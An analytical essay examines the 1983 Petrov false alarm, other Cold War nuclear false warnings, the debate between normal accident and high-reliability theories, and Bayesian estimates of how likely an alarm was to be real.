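*WarGames* earned nearly $80 million in North America. People disagreed about its message from the start. According to TCM's *War Games*, director John Badham said the film was about the danger of delegating authority to computers. Michael Sragow of Rolling Stone thought it had "an anti-nuclear point." The New York Times reviewer, quoted in *WarGames (1983)* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion, complained that the film made nuclear fears "small and manageable."

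Wired concluded that the film had influenced hackers more than defense policy. Hackers named their annual convention Defcon partly in the film's honor, and it gave them the term "wardialing" for Draper's technique. Some military officers liked the film too. William Lord, who worked near Cheyenne Mountain a few years later, remembered wondering why NORAD's real displays didn't look as good.

The film may also have encouraged a false belief about how easily someone could launch a missile. Kevin Mitnick, a hacker who went to prison for computer crimes, told Wired that he had spent nearly a year in solitary confinement because a prosecutor convinced a judge that he could start a nuclear launch by telephone. Mitnick blamed *WarGames*. His account is weak evidence of how common the belief was, because it concerns a single case and he had a grievance. Even polls might not have separated the film's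 influence from that of other events in 1983. Reagan announced his plan for a missile shield that March, and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack, reached a huge audience in November.

Campbell's 1985 article shows how the film entered the argument about false alarms. He opened with its plot, called it farfetched in some respects, and then described the real alarm of June 3, 1980, as a similar event. He also claimed that a duty officer, not the president, would have to decide whether to go to war, which confuses the power to raise an alarm with the power to launch. His summary of the film blurs the same distinction by leaving out the computer's attempt to fire the missiles. It ends with an officer who has five minutes to decide whether an attack is real, rejects what the computer shows him and trusts his own judgment.

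## Did Stanislav Petrov prevent a nuclear war in 1983?

Stanislav Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, although he made the right decision under great pressure. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's warning satellites reported five American missiles. Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He could not launch missiles himself, several command centers stood between him and the people who could, and Soviet leaders seem to have planned to wait for nuclear explosions before firing. But the evidence about those plans comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, and some experts think the leaders would have acted sooner.

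### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that processed data from the Oko satellites. The Soviet Union had formally accepted the system for service only in December 1982. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that Soviet ground radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, and that the military hoped satellites would extend this to about 30.

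Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) reconstructs the night largely from the journalist David Hoffman's interviews with Petrov. Shortly after midnight, a computer classified a satellite signal as a missile launch. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a howling siren and a red screen with the word "launch." The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest." Within minutes it had reported five launches, and the screen changed to a warning of a missile strike.

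The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. They also had a picture from the satellite's sensors, which, in Podvig's account, did not confirm the launches. Petrov told the BBC that other specialists watching the American bases had registered no missiles. Chatham House reports instead, in a case study of the alarm, that poor weather prevented a visual check. The absence of missiles in the picture is evidence against an attack only if the view was clear. Petrov's instructions were to rely on the computer in any case.

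Petrov decided the alert was false less than five minutes after it began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He called headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right.

Many accounts say that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. The BBC's article says so too, but then describes his call to headquarters. He gave his superiors his expert opinion that the alarm was false instead of reporting an attack. They probably had the alarm already, because the computer seems to have sent it up the chain of command automatically. Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's recollections that the General Staff was calling him for more information. An unsigned list of incidents, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, claims instead that the alarm never left the warning system's own command post. If the computer did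 send the alarm automatically, Petrov could not have stopped it by staying silent.

### Why he doubted the computer

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was the number of missiles. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) quotes him telling Hoffman that nobody would begin a war "with only five missiles." His training had taught him to expect hundreds. He also thought a sudden attack unlikely, even though US-Soviet relations were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard.

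Petrov also had good reason to distrust the system. Chatham House reports that 12 Oko satellites had already failed and that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The alert itself made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions.

Washington Monthly adds that Soviet radar had detected no missiles, but this was a weak reason to think the alarm was false when Petrov made his decision. The radars could not have detected a real attack until about halfway through the missiles' flight, roughly 10 minutes after he decided, so the lack of detections became useful evidence only while he was waiting.

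Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. By calling it false, he risked dismissing a real attack rather than passing on a false warning. He told the BBC he had known that nobody would be able to correct any mistake he made.

Petrov was also lucky that the system reported only five launches. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the same fault might have produced hundreds. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, so a report of hundreds would have given him a reason to believe it.

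### Sunlight on clouds

American warning satellites look down on the whole Earth, but the Oko satellites looked across its edge at the American missile fields, from orbits that reached 32,000 kilometers above northern Europe. From this angle, a rising missile would appear against the blackness of space. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds would have to cross a long stretch of air, where water vapor and carbon dioxide absorb much of the infrared. The air also hid the missile at first, so a satellite could detect it only after it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometers, or even 30 to 40, depending on the wavelength.

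Forden and colleagues think high clouds defeated this design. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, and they calculate that a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued to the sun. High clouds lie above most of the absorbing air. They usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the alignment could have made them reflect it like mirrors, sending the satellite a much stronger signal. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported one launch after another.

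They offer this explanation as a guess, and one part of it is hard to reconcile with the time of day. Midnight in Moscow was early afternoon in Montana, where the September sun stood about 40 degrees above the horizon. Level clouds can reflect sunlight like a mirror toward a satellite near the horizon only if the sun is also low, so the light probably reached the sensors in some more complicated way.

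A commission that reported to the defense minister reportedly concluded that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. This official finding is compatible with any bright reflection. RFE/RL likewise says that a program for filtering out such reflections had failed. The minister then had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, according to a 2022 post by Podvig for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project.

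The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. Two satellites looking from very different directions are unlikely to pick up the same reflection. Engineers also changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out such events. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union launched a second fleet of satellites just to get another viewing angle. In an article with Podvig and Postol, he gives another reason that may have mattered more, the need to watch the oceans for the new American Trident II submarine missile.

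### How Petrov became famous

Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-warning forces, described the alarm in a memoir that a Russian military history journal published in 1993. Petrov kept quiet for ten years because he thought the failure was shameful for the army. The story reached a wide foreign audience in February 1999, when Hoffman wrote about it in The Washington Post.

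From the beginning, people told Petrov's story partly as a warning about the present. Hoffman was also reporting that Russia's failing warning satellites left the country without coverage for almost seven hours a day. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT's *Discussion on the Current Status of Russian Early Warning System* collects the reactions. Sources in Russia's defense ministry suggested that supporters of American missile defense had paid for such claims. Podvig, whom Hoffman had quoted, agreed that satellites were missing but denied that the system was about to collapse.

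Some accounts of the incident add events. McDonald (2004) wrote that the computer "ordered a counterstrike," that Petrov "overrode the computer" and that the Soviet military then stood down its missiles. Podvig's reconstruction includes no such order, and the computer at Serpukhov-15 only reported launches. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, Petrov prevented a "panicked retaliation" by not informing his superiors. An EA Forum page quotes a description of his choice as "the most important decision of all time."

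Petrov reported the alarm as false. Concluding that he prevented a nuclear war requires assuming that the Soviet Union would have fired back as soon as he confirmed an attack, and that nobody above him would have noticed the error.

A citizens' group gave Petrov an award in 2004, and he received the Dresden Peace Prize in 2013. He died in May 2017, but the news became public only in September. He received the Future of Life Award posthumously in 2018, and some admirers now observe September 26 as Petrov Day.

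Petrov told the BBC that he had only done his job, "but they were lucky it was me on shift that night." RFE/RL reports that his superiors first praised him and promised a reward, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. Petrov believed that investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. He later said that if the army had decorated him, someone, above all the system's designers, would have had to take the blame for the system.

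### What would have happened next

Podvig argues that both assumptions behind the heroic version are wrong. His working paper sets out Soviet procedure as follows:

1. The satellite center's alarm goes to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defense Forces and then to the General Staff. Officers at each level can assess it.
2. If the General Staff considers the alarm valid, its duty officer arranges a conference call with the political and military leaders.
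3. If the leaders agree, they issue a "preliminary command." In peacetime, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes it possible to transmit one.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to launch, and they may decide not to.

If Petrov had confirmed the attack and everyone above him had believed it, the most drastic result would have been the preliminary command. The procedure would have stopped there because no warheads would have exploded.

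Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. At the time, American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to give its leaders much time. A government commission recommended riding out an attack instead. The military expected heavy losses, assuming in one document that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing for launch under attack, which here meant firing after the first explosions but before the attack was over.

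This procedure made false alarms less dangerous, but if the missiles had been real, Petrov's report might have delayed the preliminary command until the people who could issue it were dead. He took a serious risk with his country's safety, whether or not he prevented a mistaken war.

Podvig is sometimes too confident. In the Russian Nuclear Forces Project post, he wrote that it was "certain" someone would have recognized the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called this only likely. He also admitted there that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He has not changed his claim about the launch itself. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in an interview with Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

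### The case for a closer call

Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, thought the danger was much greater. He said on television that Petrov's alarm was probably the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) argues that neither superpower could risk riding out an attack, because a few warheads could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. He says the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning, and that both countries were so afraid of losing the ability to retaliate that they might have struck first in a crisis.

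Soviet leaders feared an attack in this period. The National Security Archive's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* (2018) includes a September 1984 letter in which the head of the KGB wrote that the agency's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike." In a 1989 update to an intelligence estimate, American analysts could not rule out that the Soviet Union would attack NATO first during a crisis. But neither document shows that Soviet leaders would have launched missiles because of one satellite alarm.

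Podvig agrees with Blair that the Soviet command system could technically have launched on warning. Blair worries that the leaders might not have survived an attack, which explains why they might have been tempted to launch on warning. Podvig replies that the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by building backup command posts and communications, including Perimeter.

Podvig's account is more convincing because it describes the steps between an alarm and a launch, drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces. Chatham House also believes that the Soviet posture was launch under attack. Still, Podvig calls the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent," and he does not know exactly who had to join the leaders' conference call. When Petrov was honored at the United Nations in 2006, Russia's mission there said that no one could have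 decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system. That statement supports Podvig's account, but a government would have good reason to make it even if it were untrue.

The radars also make it unlikely that this alarm would have started a war, even if Blair was right about the policy. To launch by mistake, the leaders would have had to act on a warning of five missiles within about 15 minutes, before the radars could show that nothing was coming. Blair's argument would be much stronger for an alarm showing hundreds of missiles during a crisis.

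### Other Soviet and Russian alarms

Soviet officers had dismissed false warnings before. On January 13, 1978, the commander of a radar site ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting Communist Party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack set off alarms at every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In March 1979, eight months before simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's screens, a Soviet computer processed test data for an American missile's path as real. Nobody started the launch procedure in either Soviet case.

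*Soviet / Russian False Alarms* describes an error from July 1978. A radar correctly detected a Chinese test missile that was going to land in China, but the computer announced an attack on the Soviet Union for 25 seconds. Programmers had saved memory by storing a protected area that did not match the actual border.

Petrov believed that his colleagues would have obeyed the computer, but an incident from the mid-1970s suggests that his skepticism was less unusual among Soviet officers than he thought. A malfunction sent about 30 command centers of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one division obeyed it, and all the others recognized the order as a mistake. Their response would also have worried generals, who needed officers to obey a real order.

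On January 25, 1995, the error came from radar instead of satellites, after scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues explain why Russian radar could have mistaken it for an American Trident. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The burned-out third stage rose into view behind the fourth, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would follow the missile. The nose cone also came off at about the same height and speed as a Trident's. The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A single warhead exploding there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack, so one missile was less obviously harmless than Petrov's reasoning would suggest.

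This time the satellite data was reassuring, because it showed no launches from the American missile fields. Norway had announced its launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for consulting military leaders and authorizing the preliminary command. Podvig doubts this, citing Blair among other sources. A Russian general who had been on duty told Blair that the alarm was over before anyone contacted Yeltsin. The general said Yeltsin re-enacted the event soon afterward to look tough during the war in Chechnya.

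## Are such failures inevitable in complex organizations?

Some false alarms are probably inevitable in a system as complicated as nuclear early warning, although designers could have prevented many of those on record. It is harder to say whether a false alarm must someday lead to war. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will have serious accidents no matter how well people run them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that seemed to avoid accidents to learn how they did it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both ideas against the history of American nuclear weapons, including false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

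### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Another instrument made the cooling system look too full, so the operators cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. Their reactions made sense given what they could see. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate, quotes Perrow's conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

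In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure that follows from the way a system is built, even if it happens rarely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two properties that make a system prone to such failures:

- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
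- Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, so there is little time or slack for recovery.

Such failures are inevitable only if a system is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time to work out what has gone wrong. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in familiar ways that engineers can plan for.

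A system's complexity grows faster than its size because each new part might affect every existing one. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other. NORAD's 84 computers in 1981 made 3,486 pairs, and one more computer would have added 84. Most pairs never interfere with each other, but designers have to find the ones that do, and some failures involve three or more parts.

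Perrow distrusted added safeguards because each adds another part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, argued that layers of protection also make a system harder for the people controlling it to understand.

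Safeguards have caused false alarms too. These three cases come from Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, a list by a physician who campaigned against nuclear weapons:

| Date | Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 25, 1962 | Sabotage alarm linking air bases | A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder and set off the alarm. Because of a wiring mistake, it sounded the takeoff signal for nuclear-armed fighters in Wisconsin. A car raced out to stop them on the runway. The intruder was a bear. |
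| November 1965 | Sensors near cities that reported nuclear explosions | During a power failure in the Northeast, two displays turned red for an explosion instead of yellow for a lost signal. The government's emergency planning center went on full alert. |
| October 1973 | Alarm horn at a bomber base in Michigan | Mechanics repairing the horn during a Middle East crisis set off the whole base's alarm, and B-52 crews started their engines. |

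These cases do not show that safeguards do more harm than good. Suppose a plant would have ten accidents in a century, and a new safeguard prevents eight but causes one. The plant then has three accidents instead of ten. Accident reports will cover the one the safeguard caused but not the eight it prevented.

Perrow also distinguished accidents from incidents. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, an accident damages a system so badly that it cannot be used again, while in an incident a shutdown or other remedy saves the system. By that definition, every nuclear false alarm so far has been an incident. Perrow's theory predicts that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have an accident, but not whether to expect one in ten years or a thousand.

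### Organizations that rarely fail

The Berkeley project began in the mid-1980s under Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reviews its history and influence. The researchers spent time with air traffic controllers, electricity grid operators and the crews of two Navy aircraft carriers. Roberts suggested calling an organization high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

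On the carriers, several people watched each landing, and even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations if they saw a danger. Officers normally gave orders down the chain of command, but when events sped up, people with the relevant experience took over informally. Similarly, when an air traffic controller had too many aircraft to handle, colleagues gathered to watch for anything that person might miss.

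The researchers drew a list of conditions for reliability from these observations. Leaders put safety first, backups cover for failed parts or tired people, and those closest to a problem have the authority to act. Constant training gives staff shared habits, and the organization learns from near misses. Sagan stressed that this view did not assume people were perfectly rational, only that a well-designed organization could make up for their weaknesses.

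Dulac and colleagues think the field evidence supports Perrow instead. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how the sectors interact, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. La Porte and Paula Consolini also wrote that people in these organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technology. NORAD's investigators, by contrast, could not explain how test data had reached the live screens in November 1979.

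The researchers had observed the carriers in peacetime, when safety and good performance were almost the same thing. Dulac and colleagues point out that combat changes this, citing the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Similarly, NORAD's staff practiced constantly on harmless launches but had hardly any practice at judging a warning during a nuclear crisis.

### How Sagan compared the theories

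Sagan worked out what each theory would lead a historian to expect in the military's files, and then looked for it:

| Subject | If the high-reliability school is right | If Perrow is right |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Overlapping equipment catches errors | Backups share hidden faults or confuse their operators |
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with readiness, speed and cost |
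| Authority | Trained people on the spot respond well to surprises | Crews need both strict obedience and freedom to improvise |
| Learning | The organization finds its mistakes and corrects them | People protect their reputations, and reports leave mistakes out |

Sagan considered nuclear weapons a hard test for Perrow's theory. The military had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid an accident, so if normal accidents were a danger even there, they could be a danger almost anywhere. He also used the theories to decide where to look in archives too large to read in full. But a historian who searches for near-accidents will find them, without learning how many thousands of days passed uneventfully. Sagan's evidence is therefore more useful for understanding how safeguards fail than for estimating how often they do.

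### The radars facing Cuba

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its missile-warning radars all faced north. The Air Force quickly turned three other radars toward the island in a project called Falling Leaves. The best of them, at Moorestown, New Jersey, began watching Cuba on October 24. Backups at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama, were to follow. Cuba was so close that the operators expected at most five minutes' warning. The blog post *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reprints long extracts from Sagan's account.

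On October 22, President Kennedy had announced that the United States would treat even a single nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation against the Soviet Union.

The first false warning came on October 26, when the Air Force fired a Titan II missile from Florida on a routine test. The Pentagon had already postponed a test that would have passed over Cuba, in case Soviet or Cuban forces mistook it for an attack. Apparently nobody had considered that American radar operators might make the same mistake. The operators at Moorestown were shocked to see a missile on their screens and took a few minutes to establish that it was flying away from the country. The Air Force then arranged for launch sites to notify radar operators in advance.

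Two days later, just before 9 a.m. on October 28, the Moorestown operators were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. The operators confused the two and told NORAD by telephone that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The alert spread throughout NORAD. Nobody reported an explosion at 9:02, and the operators then explained what had gone wrong. That morning, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

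Neither the tape nor the satellite alone would probably have caused the alarm. Moorestown normally received notice of passing satellites, but Phillips reports that the office responsible had been given other work for the crisis. The backup radars could not help. Laredo was not yet working on the morning of October 28, and *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an Air Force history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, records that engineers finished converting the Thomasville radar on October 29 and that it began scanning for missiles early the next morning.

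Laredo began operating later that day and soon caused another alarm. At 5:26 p.m., its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, which it trusted more, and Moorestown did not contradict it. By the time NORAD's commander heard about the warning, the missiles should have landed, and staff doubted the report. This is close to what Perrow would predict, since the backup radar produced the error and NORAD, confused about the source, gave it the main radar's credibility.

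The Air Force had learned quickly from the Titan launch, but only about missile tests. Two days later, it had the same problem with satellites. A review of everything that might cross the radars' view unannounced could have prevented all three alarms.

The official report mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended using the same system in another crisis. Sagan found the three warnings in log books, unit histories and interviews. There may have been more. A commenter on Kelly's blog who says he operated the Thomasville radar remembers a false launch warning there too. The omissions are better evidence for Perrow's view of learning than the alarms are for his view of accidents. Officers planning for the next crisis would have read that the system had worked and would not have known what to repair.

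On October 28, NORAD's staff confirmed that both warnings were false, partly by waiting for explosions that did not come. A policy of launch on warning would not have allowed them to wait.

### What Sagan concluded

Sagan also examined NORAD's later alarms and the B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968. According to Phillips, SAC could check on the radar station there through the bomber, a direct radio link and a sensor for nuclear explosions. If one of the bomber's weapons had exploded near the base, all three would have indicated an attack.

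In *Limits of safety*, a conference talk abstract, Sagan named three causes of trouble: backups in complex organizations often hide shared faults, failures spread quickly in tightly coupled organizations, and members' narrow interests limit what the organization learns. For illustration, suppose a sensor and its backup each fail on 1 day in 100. If one fault in ten affects both, they will fail together on about 1 day in 1,000, roughly ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

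NORAD fits this list only partly. It kept no records of false messages before June 1980, which must have made learning difficult. After the 1979 alarm, it began moving software tests off the live system, but the 1980 alarms came from a different piece of equipment. The sensors' direct lines, however, were independent of the faulty equipment in both years and worked as a backup should.

In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan wrote that the military had been less successful than people knew but more successful than they should reasonably have expected. He attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence.

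### The argument in 1994

The Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management published an exchange about Sagan's book in 1994. Perrow called the book extraordinary and wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity." La Porte titled his reply "A Strawman Speaks Up." He objected to being cast as the optimist, because his group had tried to explain why some organizations performed so well and had never promised that good management would prevent every accident. He and Rochlin also replied to Perrow separately.

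La Porte's objection is fair as a defense of the Berkeley researchers, but other people held the view that Sagan attacked. In June 1980, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown expressed confidence that human safeguards would catch all false alerts. Sagan's evidence counts against Brown's view even if no sociologist shared it.

The exchange also showed that the same evidence can support either theory. High reliability theorists can count the absence of accidental nuclear war as a success, while normal accident theorists can say the accident has not happened yet. After a near miss, the first group can point to the recovery and the second to the failure. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, a later article, points out that under Perrow's theory a normal accident could still happen however long a system goes without one.

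A better test is to ask what stopped each false alarm. If a safeguard worked as its designers intended, as the separate sensor lines did in June 1980, the case supports the high-reliability school. If the safeguard shared a fault with what it was protecting, as SAC's telephone lines did in 1961, the case supports Perrow. Stanislav Petrov's alarm in 1983 is mixed, because his training and skepticism helped, but he was also lucky that the computer reported only five missiles.

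### Later assessments

Researchers have not settled the dispute. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argued that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents, defines its main concepts poorly and is wrong in some crucial respects. The poor definitions are a serious problem here because, if nobody can measure complexity or coupling, it is easy to call a system complex only after it has failed.

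In 2009, Perrow objected to an attempt to combine the two theories by considering how a system changes over time. He argued that high-reliability practices cannot remove normal accidents, because these accidents come from the system's own characteristics. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia replied the same year in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, defending the combination. The core arguments had hardly changed by the time Haavik reviewed the field in *Debates and politics in safety science* (2021).

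Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but consider him too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he examined was backups. Designers can also simplify a system, separate its parts, or remove a hazard. They do not need to foresee every cause of failure, since lifeboats help no matter why a ship sinks. Leveson (2019) addressed nuclear command directly in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* and wrote that engineers and social scientists would have to solve the problem together.

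Like Perrow, Podvig (2025) considers accidents and false alarms inevitable in a system as complex as the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and he does not think the record rules out a catastrophe. He is closer to the engineers on the Soviet procedure, under which a launch normally had to wait for nuclear explosions. In Perrow's terms, this loosened the coupling between warning and response. Soviet designers also wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Perrow's theory gives good reason to doubt that anyone could show they had succeeded, because a calculation of that probability covers only the failures that analysts have imagined.

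### A check that caused false warnings

NORAD's line-test message of 1980, whose zeros a faulty chip turned into missile counts, is a small example on which to try both theories.

Perrow's theory explains the failure well. The test message was a safeguard for detecting broken lines, which would have been a nuisance, but it interacted with the warning displays in a way its designers had not foreseen and produced an apparent Soviet attack. The coupling was tight at SAC, where any sign of attack meant alerting the bombers, but looser after that because officers could telephone NORAD.

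The high-reliability school can explain the recovery. Officers had another source of information, people at several command posts compared what they saw, and NORAD later redesigned the message. But NORAD learned slowly, since it took more than one false alarm to find a repair that worked.

This particular failure doesn't look inevitable under either theory. If the test message had contained no missile counts, the same broken chip would have produced nonsense instead of a false attack warning. NORAD's redesign removed this dangerous interaction without adding another layer of protection. Dulac and colleagues recommend this kind of repair, and Perrow overlooks it in his argument against safeguards.

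### What the theories imply for machine launch authority

Perrow's theory is a strong argument against letting a computer launch missiles, because doing so would remove most of the remaining slack between a warning and a war. An unforeseen interaction like the one at Moorestown could then lead to a launch before anyone understood it. Designers could add more sensors and tests, but each would create new interactions. Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems should not be built if their accidents would be catastrophic.

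The high-reliability school leads to a similar conclusion for different reasons. The organizations it studies became reliable through constant practice, and they let people close to a problem stop the operation. A carrier's crew can land thousands of aircraft and learn from every bad approach, but nobody can practice deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons during a real attack. The same reasoning supports automation much more strongly earlier in the process, because computers sort infrared signals every day and their operators can find out when the computers were wrong.

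The theories differ more about the value of keeping a person in charge. If the Berkeley researchers are right, a well-trained officer with the authority to say no adds real protection. For Perrow, that officer is another part of the system, and a president with three minutes and one source of information is still tightly coupled to the warning. By Perrow's standard, waiting for confirmed explosions protects against false alarms better than requiring a president's approval within three minutes.

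## What can the record of false alarms prove?

The false alarms on record show that some automatic launch rules would have started a nuclear war by mistake. They are much weaker evidence about how likely an accidental war is, or about how well people would recognize a real attack, because neither an accidental launch nor a real attack has ever happened.

### Counting the conferences

Between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, American command posts held 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences, almost seven a day, and 147 more about possible threats to North America, about two a week. They held four second-level conferences, called Threat Assessment Conferences, or one every four and a half months, and no Missile Attack Conference.

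One of the four Threat Assessment Conferences followed real Soviet missile launches in March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the "fan" of one missile's track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the conference after five minutes, when they determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll.

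Counts also differ between sources. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War?* gave 148 possible threats and five Threat Assessment Conferences for the same 18 months. The five may include the alarm of June 6, 1980, which officers did not raise to a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the White House memo written that day.

Marsh obtained figures from the Air Force for a longer period:

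| Year | Conferences about possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold, while the second-level Threat Assessment Conferences stopped. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. The Threat Assessment Conferences probably stopped partly because NORAD's commander had begun halting the process when a sensor site could not confirm a launch. These numbers therefore depend on procedures as well as mistakes, and neither column shows whether the equipment was getting better or worse.

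### How likely was an alarm to be real?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that one of these warnings was real. Let *a* be the number of real attacks a year and *f* the number of false warnings a year that reach a given level. If every real attack also reaches that level, the share of warnings that are real is

*a* / (*a* + *f*)

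Four Threat Assessment Conferences in a year and a half make *f* about 2.67. If real attacks came once a century, *a* would be 0.01 and the share would be 0.01 / 2.68, or about 0.4 percent. An officer who knew only that someone had called a Threat Assessment Conference should have been 99.6 percent sure that there was no attack. For the next level down, a conference about a possible threat, the chance of a real attack would have been about 1 in 9,800.

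The 0.4 percent depends on the choice of years. Marsh's table has six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years, which would raise the figure to about 1.2 percent. The figure depends just as much on the value of *a*, which nobody knows, so once a century is only an assumption.

Officers also have evidence beyond the fact that a conference is under way. Suppose a separate radar then also reports an attack, and such a report is 1,000 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. The odds of a real attack rise from 267 to 1 against to almost 4 to 1 in favor, or 79 percent. The low starting probability is therefore a good reason to wait for a second sensor, but not to dismiss its confirmation.

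### What a crisis changes

In a crisis, *a* goes up. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), US intelligence in fall 2022 saw a 50 percent chance that President Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later spoke of the possibility of Russian nuclear use going "from 5 to 15 per cent." These estimates were about battlefield weapons, not an attack on the United States, but they show how much officials' expectations can change.

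Suppose officials thought there was a 5 percent chance of an attack on the United States during a 30-day crisis. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, they should expect 0.22 false Threat Assessment Conferences in that time. The chance that a given conference was about a real attack would then be about 19 percent. If they put the risk of attack at 15 percent, it would be about 41 percent, or about 100 times the 0.4 percent chance in calm times, even though the sensors had not improved.

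But *f* may rise as well. The radars facing Cuba in October 1962 produced three false warnings in three days. If false warnings increase in proportion to the chance of an attack, an alarm is no more likely to be real than it was before the crisis, though officers might be more willing to believe it.

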